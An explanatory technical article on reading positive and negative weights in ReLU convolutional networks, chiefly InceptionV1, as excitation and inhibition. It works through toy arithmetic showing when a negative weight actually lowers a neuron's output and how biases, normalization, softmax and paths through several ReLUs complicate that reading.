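# Reading signed convolution weights as excitation and inhibition in ReLU networks

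## InceptionV1, its signed weights and the claim made about them

A neural network that classifies images has layers of simple units called neurons. Numbers called weights, which can be positive or negative, set how strongly each neuron affects the neurons after it. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, read a positive weight as excitation and a negative weight as inhibition, terms borrowed from neuroscience. They combine many such readings to explain how a network recognises a curve, a dog's head or a car. The practice took shape in the Circuits articles, a series that began in March 2020 in the online journal Distill and was written mostly by a group at OpenAI around Chris Olah. Most of the examples come from one network, InceptionV1.

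### The network

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They built it for that year's ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The network takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, passes it through 22 layers with weights, and outputs a score for each class.

InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine larger blocks. The Circuits articles call these blocks mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b, or 3a, 3b and 4a for short. Each block has four parallel branches. Three apply a 1×1, a 3×3 and a 5×5 convolution respectively, and the fourth applies a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, followed by a 1×1 convolution. The block then stacks the four outputs and passes them to the next block. Mixed3b receives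 256 channels, each a map of 28 by 28 values, and outputs 480: 128 from the 1×1 branch, 192 from the 3×3 branch, 96 from the 5×5 branch and 64 from the pooling branch.

A channel holds the outputs of one detector at every position in the image. Because the detector has the same weights everywhere, the Circuits authors usually treat the whole channel as one neuron, which gives the network about 10,000 neurons. They write 3b:379 for channel 379 of mixed3b.

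What joins one neuron to another in a convolution is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe the weights between two convolutional layers as an array with four indices: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fix the two channels and a flat grid remains, 5 by 5 in a 5×5 convolution. To compute its output at a position (x, y), neuron j multiplies each nearby activation by the matching weight, adds everything up over all input channels i and all offsets (u, v), and adds a constant of its own, the bias b:

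```
z_j(x, y) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_(u,v) W[u, v, i, j] · a_i(x+u, y+v)
a_j(x, y) = max(0, z_j(x, y))
```

The sum z is the pre-activation, which can have either sign. The second line is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. Its result, a, is the activation, and a neuron "fires" when a is above zero. A ReLU is open when z is above zero, so changes in z pass through, and closed when z is below zero, so the output stays at zero. InceptionV1 has a ReLU after every convolution, so the activations one convolution receives from another are never negative.

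A toy case with one input channel and a 3×3 grid shows the arithmetic. Say the early neuron detects short horizontal lines, the later one detects longer horizontal lines, the later neuron's bias is −4, and the grid between them is

```
 0   −1    0
 2    3    2
 0   −1    0
```

If the early neuron has activation 1 at the three positions of the middle row and 0 elsewhere, the later neuron's pre-activation is 2 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 3, and its activation is also 3. If the early neuron also has activation 2 just above the centre, that adds −2, and the later activation falls to 1. With another 2 just below the centre, the pre-activation drops to −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. The same early neuron raises the later one from some positions and lowers it from others, so strictly the sign belongs to each weight in the grid, and the pair of neurons as a whole may not have one.

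### Naming the two ends of a weight

A person can't interpret the grid of weights between channel 147 of one layer and channel 379 of the next without knowing what the two channels respond to. Olah (2020) says in the slides for the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that researchers must understand the neurons correctly before they can understand the weights that connect them.

Researchers usually name neurons using feature visualization. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from an image of random noise, compute how each pixel would have to change to make a chosen neuron fire more, change the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph that activates the neuron also contains things that merely tend to occur alongside the cause. Voss and colleagues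 compare the resulting pictures to the variable names a programmer makes up while taking apart a compiled program.

The names can be wrong, though. Without constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but appears in no photograph, so researchers constrain it, for example by slightly shifting and rotating the image at every step. It also tends to show only one of the things that a neuron responds to. The plain visualization of unit 143 in mixed4a shows eyes and downward curves, which suggest the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images together and rewarded differences between them, some of the images had no eyes, and "fur texture" turned out to be a better description. One of the photographs that activate the unit shows a spoon. A reader who had labeled the unit "dog head" would have misread all of its connections,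 both positive and negative.

Olah estimated in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. The names given to curve neurons are therefore better supported than those given to car neurons.

### The claim

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the Circuits series in *Zoom In* with three claims they called speculative: that networks contain understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The circuits claim includes a two-sentence explanation of what a weight's sign means. If the earlier neuron fires at the position the weight belongs to, it excites the later neuron when the weight is positive and inhibits it when the weight is negative. This explanation applies to one cell of the weight grid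 at a time, and only to images on which the earlier neuron is active there.

Olah and colleagues caution that many of the neurons they discuss sit behind a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels before the large convolution. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, it reduces 256 channels to 32, which cuts the weights from 614,400 to about 85,000. The network therefore stores no 5×5 grid of weights between a neuron in mixed3a and a neuron in that branch. Olah and colleagues compute the grids they display by multiplying the two sets of weights, which ignores the ReLU in between.

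Three cases did more than the definition to make the claim persuasive. In each, once the neurons had been named, the signs of the weights formed a pattern that a person could have designed.

The curve detectors in mixed3b are the cleanest example. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Their input comes mainly from simpler line and curve detectors one layer earlier. Between early and late detectors of the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights along the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. They interpret this to mean that the late neuron detects small pieces of curve tangent to its own curve at each point. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative all along the curve. When two orientations are close but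 unequal, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two curves align better.

Later that year Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, laid out the full set of grids between four early and four late curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. Same-orientation pairs have excitatory weights and opposite pairs have inhibitory ones, and the whole pattern turns as the orientation turns. This is better evidence than any single grid. A convolution forces a detector to have the same weights at every position, but nothing in InceptionV1 forces the weights to be the same after a rotation, so training must have arrived at much the same arrangement four times over. It is hard to put that down to chance, or to a researcher's eye for patterns. On the other hand, they chose these four because their weights were clean and their spacing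 even, and they said so. Neither article accounts for the many small weights that also feed a curve detector. Voss and colleagues, who generally look at the largest weights, admit that they do not know how much of the story the small ones hold. (A separate check, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, belongs with the tests by intervention.)

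The dog-head reading is more ambitious because it spans four layers. ImageNet has around a hundred kinds of dog, and many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to them. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. At each step, the neurons of one pathway have negative weights to the neurons of the other, which they say sharpens the contrast between the two. The neurons at the end have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. They call this "unioning over cases", and they remark that the mutual inhibition makes the circuit somewhat like an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. Details of the weight grids also fit this account. The units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side, and in the final step the excitatory regions for left-facing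 and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at one point.

It is less clear how much of the final response depends on this arrangement. Olah and colleagues note that information about parts of the head also reaches the later detectors by more direct routes, outside the left and right pathways. They said they would test their theory of the circuit by editing its weights, so at that stage they had interpreted the weights but not yet shown what the inhibition does.

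The simplest case is the car detector, neuron 447 of mixed4c, which responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Voss and colleagues also found this layout by visualizing the full set of weights over the input neurons at each position of the grid, which produced window-like images above wheel-like ones. The position of a weight matters as well as its sign, because a detector that summed windows and wheels wherever they occurred would respond just as strongly to an upside-down car. The car feature becomes harder to interpret in the next layer, where the network spreads it over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

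In its author credits, *Zoom In* names Gabriel Goh as the discoverer of the first motif, the series' term for a pattern that recurs across many circuits. The credits describe this motif as "using negative weights for specialization". The curve detectors fit that description. Positive weights from early curves make the late neuron respond to curves, and negative weights from the opposing orientations narrow the response to one kind of curve. So the group was already interpreting negative weights as ruling something out before it had published anything on circuits.

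### Three meanings of "inhibits"

That idea goes well beyond the sign of a number. When somebody writes that a right-facing dog-head neuron inhibits a left-facing one, the sentence can carry any of these statements:

- The weight from one to the other is negative.
- On some images, the right-facing neuron lowers the output of the left-facing one.
- The network uses the weight to keep right-facing heads from setting off the left-facing neuron.

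Each claim needs its own evidence. Anyone with a copy of the network can check whether a weight is negative, at least where a single layer joins the two neurons. The curve grids show which weights are negative for the neurons they cover, subject to the reservation about the bottleneck.

Whether the earlier neuron ever lowers the later neuron's output also depends on the images. In the toy grid above, suppose the earlier neuron has activation 2 just above the centre and 0 everywhere else. The later neuron's pre-activation falls from −4 to −6, but its output stays at zero. If this were the only situation that occurred in real photographs, the negative weight would never change the later neuron's output. Ruling this out requires images on which the earlier neuron fires at the right place while the later neuron's other inputs are strong enough to make it fire, and inspecting the weights cannot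 show how common such images are.

The statement about use is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to support. It requires the earlier neuron to represent the thing in question, so any doubts about naming apply here too. It also requires that the later neuron would respond to that thing if the weight were removed. The equivariance article offers suggestive evidence from neurons that detect a spot of one colour on a background of another. Each has a positive weight from the earlier neuron of the same hue, negative weights from neurons of slightly different hues, and weights near zero from neurons of very different hues. Olah and colleagues explain that very different hues do inhibit one another in the first layers, but that the network has already separated them by the later layers, where inhibition concentrates on the colours that are still easy to confuse. This is the pattern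 we would expect if the negative weights served to exclude similar hues. But the inference rests on the pattern of weights alone, in units that Olah and colleagues picked for their straightforward circuits. Testing it requires more than examining further weights, because it predicts that the neuron would begin to fire for neighbouring hues if the negative weights were removed.

Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights do. They also described a neuron, 4e:55, that makes such a prediction hard to word because it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Even if a negative weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron did lower that neuron's output on real photographs, it would still be unclear whether the network is excluding cats, cars or neither.

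## What the sign of a single weight guarantees

A negative weight from unit 4e:55 to a neuron in the next layer limits the unit's possible effects on that neuron, whatever the unit represents. This limit follows from a few lines of algebra and is weaker than the word "inhibits" suggests.

### Direction and size

Pick one later neuron at one position in the image, and one cell of one of its weight grids. Let w be the weight in that cell and a the activation of the earlier neuron, the source, at the matching position. Everything else that enters the later neuron's pre-activation (its other weighted inputs and its bias) adds up to some number r, for "the rest". Then

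```
z = r + w·a
effect of the source on the output = ReLU(r + w·a) − ReLU(r)
```

The second line compares the neuron's actual output with what its output would be if the source contributed nothing through this weight. The comparison can leave everything else unchanged because neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another.

Since a is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, so w·a is either zero or has the same sign as w. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. The source can therefore only lower the output or leave it unchanged if w is negative, and only raise it or leave it unchanged if w is positive. This holds on every image, regardless of what either neuron responds to.

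The size of the effect is another matter. For an inhibitory weight, write k for the size of the weighted input, |w|·a:

```
effect = −k    if r ≥ k
effect = −r    if 0 < r < k
effect =  0    if r ≤ 0
```

An inhibitor can reduce a unit's output only by as much as the other inputs have raised it. The weight and the source's activation determine the maximum reduction, k, but the actual reduction also depends on r, which a diagram of one weight doesn't show.

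The proof covers weights the network stores between two adjacent layers. The curve-detector grids in *Zoom In* are products of weights across a bottleneck, with a ReLU in the middle, so they need a separate argument.

### One inhibitor, three outcomes

Take a neuron with bias −1 and two inputs. The excitatory input a1 has weight 2. The inhibitory input a2 has weight −3 and sits at activation 1 throughout, so its weighted input is always −3. Only a1 changes:

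| a1 | z without inhibitor | Output without inhibitor | z with inhibitor | Output with inhibitor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | −3 |

At a1 = 0 the neuron would be silent even without the inhibitor, which only pushes the pre-activation further below zero. At a1 = 1 the inhibitor silences a neuron that would have fired weakly, so its −3 lowers the output by only 1. At a1 = 3 it lowers the output by the full 3. The inhibitor starts to affect the output once a1 passes 0.5 and has its full effect from a1 = 2 upward.

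Inhibition by a negative weight is conditional, because the weight changes the output only when something else would have made the neuron fire. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of what negative weights are for on this fact. Its example is a banana detector that must not respond to duck bills. An inhibitory input from a duck feature is useful on a photograph of a duck, where the bill would otherwise activate the detector. On a photograph with nothing banana-like in it, the same input makes no difference. Hamblin and colleagues point out that a very negative pre-activation has no benefit in itself, because the ReLU maps both −4 and −400 to zero.

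A ReLU neuron can output zero on most inputs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the curve neuron 3b:379 had a mean pre-activation of about −200 across ImageNet and fired in 11 per cent of cases. In the other 89 per cent, removing any one inhibitory input would either have left the output at zero or made the neuron fire, and the pre-activation alone doesn't show which. If the pre-activation was −200 and one inhibitor contributed −50 of that, the pre-activation would have been −150 without it and the output still zero. If the inhibitor contributed −250, the neuron would have fired at 50 without it.

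In the same recordings, the images with the lowest pre-activations showed curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. This fits the effect that negative weights should have on the pre-activation. But when a neuron is that far below zero, removing any single inhibitory input will usually leave its output at zero, so these images are a poor test of whether opposing curves inhibit each other's output.

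### The gradient can be zero when the inhibition matters

A natural measure of the inhibitor's influence is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a2 changes slightly. In the example, the gradient is −3 when the ReLU is open and 0 when it is closed.

At a1 = 1 and a2 = 1, the ReLU outputs zero and its gradient is zero. Lowering a2 to 0.9 raises z from −2 to −1.7, so the output is still zero. Removing the inhibitor entirely raises the activation to 1. The gradient describes only small changes from the current input, and here the neuron doesn't fire until a2 drops below one third.

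The gradient is also zero at a1 = 0, where removing the inhibitor has no effect. So the gradient measured after the ReLU is the same whether the inhibitor is silencing the neuron or inactive. The gradient of the pre-activation is −3 in all three rows of the table, including the row where the output doesn't change. Attribution methods, which estimate each input's share in a response, make one of these two errors unless they are designed to avoid both.

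### Excitation below threshold

An input with a positive weight can also raise z without changing the output. With a2 = 1, raising a1 from 0 to 1 lifts z from −4 to −2, and the output stays at zero. This can happen without the inhibitory input too. With a2 = 0 and a1 = 0.4, the excitatory input contributes 0.8, which is less than the 1 needed to overcome the bias.

At a1 = 3 the excitatory input contributes 6 to z but raises the output only from 0 to 2, because the first 4 units cancel the inhibitor and the bias. Removing a1 lowers the output by 2 and removing a2 raises it by 3, so their individual effects are +2 and −3. These sum to −1, but together the inputs raise the output from 0 to 2. So we can't divide a neuron's output into shares by deleting its inputs one at a time and adding up the changes. The weighted inputs and the bias add up to the pre-activation, 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, which the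 ReLU passes on unchanged only when it is open.

### What the bias changes

If the same neuron has a bias of +1, it outputs 1 with no input. The inhibitor's effects at a1 = 0, 1 and 3 become −1, −3 and −3. The inhibitor can now reduce the output without any excitatory input, because the bias alone makes the output positive.

A positive bias also allows a neuron to fire without any excitatory weights. For example, ReLU(1 − 3·a2) is 1 when a2 is absent and 0 once a2 reaches one third, so the neuron detects the absence of a2. With the same weight but a bias of −1, the neuron never fires on any image, even though a diagram of the weights looks identical.

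Circuits are usually presented as diagrams of weights, which leave out biases. Each grid in *Visualizing Weights* shows the weights between a pair of channels, whereas a bias belongs to the output channel alone. The omission matters most for neurons thought to detect the absence of something. Voss and colleagues describe unit 208 of mixed3b as a detector of black-and-white centres, and when they multiply its weights through to an earlier layer, they find that it detects the absence of colour in the middle. For a neuron to respond to a colourless centre, something has to keep it above zero when the colour is absent. Other excitatory inputs could do this, and the diagram would show them, but so could a positive bias, which the diagram would omit.

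Printing the bias beside the grid would help, but it would not be enough to show whether an inhibitor acts at once or only conditionally, because that depends on the usual value of r. An input that is active on nearly every image behaves almost like part of the bias. If a1 is around 2 on most photographs, its weighted input is around 4, and a neuron with a stored bias of −1 acts as if its bias were +3.

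### First-layer inputs and max pooling

Olah and colleagues are very nearly right to describe every neuron in InceptionV1 as a linear combination of the previous layer's neurons followed by a ReLU. The exceptions affect the guarantee in different ways, and some allow one neuron to suppress another even when no weight is negative.

The first layer receives colour values rather than activations. Szegedy and colleagues subtract the mean from each colour channel, so a pixel with less red than average has a negative red value, and a weight of −3 on an input of −1 contributes +3. The sign still guarantees that increasing an input with a negative weight can't increase the output. But a negative weight no longer means that the presence of red suppresses the neuron, because an input of zero now means an average amount of red.

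Hamblin and colleagues found that, for units in InceptionV1's first convolution, the image patches with the lowest pre-activations look much like those with the highest, but with the colours reversed. If the highest patches have orange above black, the lowest have black above orange. A weighted sum behaves this way when its inputs can change sign, because flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the sum. In late layers, the two sets of images bore no visible relation to each other. Volunteers learned to predict one set from the other for the first layer but not for later ones. Later layers receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so a dog-head activation has no negative counterpart that could drive the next neuron the opposite way.

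Max pooling, the first step in the fourth branch of each block, preserves the direction of an effect but can shrink or erase it. Suppose the inhibitor lowers the neuron in the example from 5 to 2 at one position. If the neighbouring position has the value 4, the pooled value falls only from 5 to 4, so an effect of −3 becomes −1. The pooled value doesn't change if the neighbour is at 6. InceptionV1 also pools between some of its blocks, so many of its weights act on a local maximum.

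### Suppression without a negative weight

Local response normalization does break the link between sign and effect. It divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of nearby channels at the same position:

```
a_i' = a_i / (1 + (α/n) · Σ_j a_j²)^β
```

The sum runs over n neighbouring channels, including channel i itself. If a neighbour fires strongly, the divisor grows and a_i' shrinks. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, used a version of this step. VITALab's *AlexNet* (2017), a short summary of the original paper, quotes that paper's description of the step as "a form of lateral inhibition".

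InceptionV1 also has the step. Szegedy and colleagues leave it out of their table of layers, but their diagram of the whole network shows it twice before mixed3a, once after the first pooling layer and once after the 3×3 convolution that follows. They don't give its constants. A GoogLeNet configuration file from Princeton, for a version trained on a different set of photographs, sets n to 5, α to 0.0001 and β to 0.75, and those values are good enough for an illustration.

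If channel i has activation 100 and its neighbours are silent, its normalized value is about 87. If a neighbouring channel j then fires at 300, i's normalized value drops to about 44, and j's is about 132. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weight 1 from channel i, weight 0.1 from channel j, and no bias. When j starts to fire, the neuron's output falls from 87 to 57, so j inhibits the neuron on this input even though its weight is positive.

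The guarantee holds again if we treat the value after normalization as the source, since that value is still never negative. Szegedy and colleagues place both normalization steps before the Inception blocks, so the connections from mixed3a onward, including those to the curve detectors in mixed3b, do not pass through either step.

The last layer computes a score for each class without a ReLU. The sign of a weight is as informative here as anywhere in the network, because a neuron with activation a and weight w adds exactly w·a to the score on every image. But the network then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probabilities sum to 1, so raising one score lowers every other class's probability. For example, if there are only two classes, they start with equal scores, and a neuron with activation 1 has weight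 +1 to the first and +3 to the second, the first class's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12 despite its positive weight.

In general, if p_k is the probability of class k and w_k is the neuron's weight to it, then

```
rate of change of p_k with a = p_k · (w_k − Σ_j p_j·w_j)
```

A small increase in the neuron's activation raises the probability p_k of class k if w_k is above the average weight across classes, and lowers it if w_k is below. This average counts each class in proportion to its current probability. Adding 10 to all of the neuron's final-layer weights would therefore make most of them positive without changing any probability. The activation also has little effect on p_k when p_k is close to 0 or 1, which is one reason Hamblin and colleagues use the class scores without the softmax.

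### Why networks need negative weights at all

Suppression can arise without negative weights, but Wang, Powell and colleagues (2023) prove in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* that networks with non-decreasing activation functions, such as the ReLU, need negative weights to be universal approximators. If every weight in such a network is zero or positive, there are continuous functions that it cannot approximate closely, however many neurons it has and whatever its biases. Ordinary networks, with weights of both signs, do not have this limit.

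The proof applies the one-neuron argument above to each layer in turn. If all the weights are non-negative, raising any coordinate of the input cannot lower any pre-activation in the first layer, so it cannot lower any activation there or in later layers. An input that is at least as large as another in every coordinate therefore produces an output that is at least as large.

Wang and colleagues then consider exclusive or (XOR), the function to which Olah and colleagues likened the dog-head circuit. XOR is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1). A network without negative weights must satisfy F(0,0) ≤ F(1,0) ≤ F(1,1), so its output can't rise and then fall. At one of these points, its output is off by at least 0.5, which is no better than always answering 0.5.

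One negative weight is enough to repair this. Wang and colleagues do it by flipping a single output weight in a network with three hidden neurons, and two hidden neurons will also do:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2)
```

For (1, 0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so y is 1. For (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so y is 0. The negative weight lowers y only for (1, 1), when h1 is already raising it, so this is conditional inhibition again.

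The limit goes well beyond XOR. A network without negative weights can't respond only to a middle range of values. For example, it can't respond to a plain patch of medium brightness without also responding to darker or brighter ones. Wang and colleagues extend the result to convolutions, which are equivalent to matrix multiplications, and to max pooling and skip connections.

Local response normalization and the softmax fall outside the proof, because both can lower one value when another rises. A classifier that uses h1 and h2 from the network above, with a score of h1 for "on" and 2·h2 + 0.5 for "off", has only positive weights. The softmax gives "on" a probability of 0.38 for (0, 0), 0.62 for (1, 0) and 0.38 for (1, 1), so choosing the likelier class solves XOR. Wang and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to problems with several classes, but that can't be true of a network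 that picks the class with the highest score. They acknowledge that biology has other ways of adjusting behaviour. The jellyfish they describe have only excitatory connections, but can switch between swimming gently while feeding and contracting hard to escape by changing the electrical properties of their neurons.

The more important limit for a circuit reading is that the theorem concerns only whether negative weights exist somewhere in the network. Wang and colleagues call this a first-order property and leave the arrangement of signs to later work. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, still describe the role of signed weights in representation as unclear. The XOR network shows how little the theorem implies about any single negative weight. If we add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), and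 connect it to the output with a weight of −5, the network has two negative weights, but the one larger in magnitude has no effect for inputs between 0 and 1 because h3 never fires.

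## Signs along paths that cross more than one ReLU

In the XOR network with two hidden neurons, the input x1 reaches the output by two routes. The route through h1 has weights 1 and 1, and the route through h2 has weights 1 and −2. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives 1 − 2 = −1. This negative sum correctly indicates inhibition when x2 is 1, because raising x1 from 0 to 1 then lowers the output from 1 to 0. When x2 is 0, the same change raises the output from 0 to 1.

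In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues call such a number an expanded weight. They compute it by taking gradients through the network after removing each nonlinearity or replacing it with the closest linear operation. Many of the grids in the Circuits articles show expanded weights, so the guarantee for a single stored weight doesn't apply to them.

### The ReLU inside the bottleneck

The curve-detector grids skip a single ReLU, the one inside the bottleneck that reduces mixed3a's 256 channels to 32 before the 5×5 convolution.

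Take one cell of such a grid. Let a be the source's activation, U_m the weight from the source to bottleneck neuron m, V_m the weight from m to the later neuron, and r_m everything else in m's pre-activation. Then

```
expanded weight:   E = Σ_m U_m·V_m
predicted change:  E·a
actual change:     Σ_m V_m·[ReLU(r_m + U_m·a) − ReLU(r_m)]
```

Both changes are in the later neuron's pre-activation. They agree if every bottleneck neuron on the way is active both with and without the source.

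Voss and colleagues skip the bottleneck because its neurons compress so much information that they are often polysemantic. A diagram of the stored weights would connect early curves to 32 neurons that nobody can name, and those neurons to late curves. Olah and colleagues also find it useful to treat the two convolutions as a single low-rank matrix. Here, low rank means that the 256 channels can influence the branch in at most 32 independent ways.

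A rule much like the one for a single weight applies to each route through the bottleneck. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change in its input, so the route through m moves the later pre-activation in the direction of U_m·V_m or not at all, and by at most |U_m·V_m|·a. If no two of the 32 products have opposite signs, the expanded weight has the right sign on every image, although it may overstate the size of the effect.

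When the weight products along different paths have different signs, the expanded weight can have the wrong sign. Suppose a source with activation 4 feeds two bottleneck neurons, each with weight 1, and these feed a later neuron with weights +2 and −3. The expanded weight is −1, so the predicted change in the later neuron's input is −4. If other inputs hold the second bottleneck neuron at −10, the source raises it only to −6 and it stays inactive. If the first is already active without the source, the actual change is +8. A grid that showed −1 in this cell would have the wrong sign for this image. Whether the sign is also wrong for other images depends on the other 255 channels of mixed3a at that position.

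Adding the positive and negative products separately would show where this can happen. Here the sums are 2 and −3, so a source with activation 4 can change the pre-activation by anything from −12 to +8. If either sum is zero, the sign in the grid is reliable.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the skipped ReLU does not create the sign patterns in the Circuits articles. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. The strongest weights come from two groups of neurons in conv2d2, the convolution before mixed3a. One group responds to high spatial frequencies (fine texture) and the other to low ones, and each group excites a detector from one side and inhibits it from the other. These weights are products across a bottleneck, and Schubert and colleagues acknowledge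 that the bottleneck may be part of the reason the two groups separate so cleanly. But they found similar groups, with nearly mirror-image weights, in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, which don't have this bottleneck. That supports the overall pattern for this family of neurons, but doesn't show whether any particular cell in an InceptionV1 grid has the right sign.

Schubert and colleagues write that linearizing in general is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". They use it for the narrower question of how the earlier neuron would have affected the later one if the neurons in between had fired.

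### Inhibiting an inhibitor

That condition matters most when a path contains two negative weights. Suppose s inhibits m with weight −1 and m inhibits t with weight −2. The expanded weight from s to t is +2, the same as a direct excitatory weight of 2.

If m is silent anyway, s does nothing, because it only pushes m further below zero. If m stands at 3 and s fires at 5, m drops to 0 and t's pre-activation rises by 6, since m had been taking 6 away. The expanded weight predicts a rise of 10. Raising s to 50 would add nothing more. With r for m's pre-activation in the absence of s,

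```
change in t's pre-activation = 2·min(s, max(r, 0))
```

So s can at most remove m's inhibition of t. If t's bias and other inputs wouldn't make it fire with m at zero, t stays at zero however active s is. A direct weight of +2 has no such limit, and a strong enough source could make t fire on its own.

The order of the signs matters as well. The table gives the change in t's pre-activation when s goes from 0 to 5, for four paths with the same weight sizes:

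| m's pre-activation without s | +1, then +2 | +1, then −2 | −1, then +2 | −1, then −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +10 | −10 | −6 | +6 |
| 8 | +10 | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Predicted from the expanded weight | +10 | −10 | −10 | +10 |

The two middle paths both have an expanded weight of −2, but when m would otherwise be −2, the path that begins with a positive weight lowers t by 6 and the other has no effect. A path that begins with a positive weight can activate m when it is inactive, whereas one that begins with a negative weight has an effect only if m is already active, and no further effect once m reaches zero.

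InceptionV1 has "negative, then positive" paths. Unit 208 of mixed3b, which detects colourless centres, gets its strongest input from black-and-white detectors in mixed3a, and nearly all the large weights into such detectors are negative and come from colour neurons. When Voss and colleagues multiply the weights through, colour in the centre appears as a direct inhibitor of unit 208. By the arithmetic above, colour should lower the unit along these paths only by reducing the black-and-white detectors' output. Once that output is zero, a more vivid red in the same place should have no further effect.

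In *Denoising Autoencoder with Modulated Lateral Connections Learns Invariant Representations of Natural Images*, Rasmus, Raiko and Valpola (2014) describe networks that seem to use this ceiling. They trained autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their own input, to remove noise from 16 by 16 pixel patches of photographs. The networks used ReLUs and tied weights, meaning that the same weights carry a signal up to a higher layer and back down. Some second-layer neurons barely changed their response when the patch shifted by a few pixels. Their negative weights were stronger than their positive ones and far more numerous. A signal that goes up and back down through the same negative weight is multiplied by it twice, so the product of the weights is positive.

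Rasmus and colleagues interpret these double negatives as a logical OR. They illustrate this with a ReLU neuron that has three inputs, each 0 or 1, weights of −1 and a bias of 1. It outputs 1 if no input is on and 0 otherwise, so 1 minus its output is the OR of the inputs. Once one input is on, turning on the others changes nothing, whereas expanded weights of +1 for each input would predict a response three times as large with all three on as with one. Weights of +1 and a bias of −2 give a logical AND, because the output is zero unless all three inputs are on.

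The OR reading is an inference from the weights and the shape of the ReLU. It fits best in the simplest of Rasmus and colleagues' networks. In their most successful version, the downward signal passes through a sigmoid, a smooth function with an upper and a lower limit, and scales another signal instead of entering a ReLU. They also stopped measuring a weight's importance by its size, because removing a large weight into a neuron already stuck at its limit would make little difference. Instead, they ranked connections by how much of the later neuron's variation each one accounts for.

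### Routes that cancel

A single path can exaggerate an effect but can't reverse it. Once there are two paths, the expanded weight can miss an effect altogether. Let L and R be the activations of one texture neuron just to the left and just to the right of a vertical line, and let

```
m1 = ReLU(L − R)
m2 = ReLU(R − L)
t  = m1 + m2 = |L − R|
```

The expanded weight from L to t is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, and the one from R is also 0, so a diagram of expanded weights would show no connection between the texture neuron and t. But t is 5 when L is 5 and R is 0, and 0 when both are 5.

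Texture on the left raises t if the right side is smooth, but lowers t if the right side is covered in the same texture, because without it the two sides would contrast. The direction of the effect therefore depends on R, which would be impossible with one stored weight. Replacing the 0 with a plus or a minus would thus be wrong too.

The first two layers of InceptionV1 contain a similar case. Most of the first layer's edge filters come in pairs whose weights are roughly negatives of each other, so the two filters respond to edges with opposite sides dark. Some second-layer neurons have positive weights from both filters and respond to an edge whichever side is darker. The two sets of weights should largely cancel when multiplied through to the pixels, even though these neurons depend on the pixels.

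### The boundary detector

Voss and colleagues illustrate the problem with unit 345 of mixed3b, which responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It combines cues from edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines, and the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a. These detectors help because a camera often leaves the background out of focus, so a sharply textured object borders a smooth blur. The object may be on either side of the boundary, so unit 345 has strong positive weights, arranged along a vertical line, both from detectors that respond to texture on the left and from detectors that respond to texture on the right.

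Conv2d2 89 is one of the neurons that feed the high-low frequency detectors. Its weights to a given detector are positive on one side of the grid and negative on the other, and the sides are swapped for a detector of the reverse transition. Unit 345 adds the two kinds of detector together, so at each position it has both an excitatory and an inhibitory route from conv2d2 89. The weights from conv2d2 89 to the high-low frequency detectors have strong, clear patterns, but the pattern mostly disappears in the expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to unit 345. Voss and colleagues conclude that high-frequency neurons two layers back both excite and inhibit the boundary detector, depending on the context, even though the expanded weights show neither effect.

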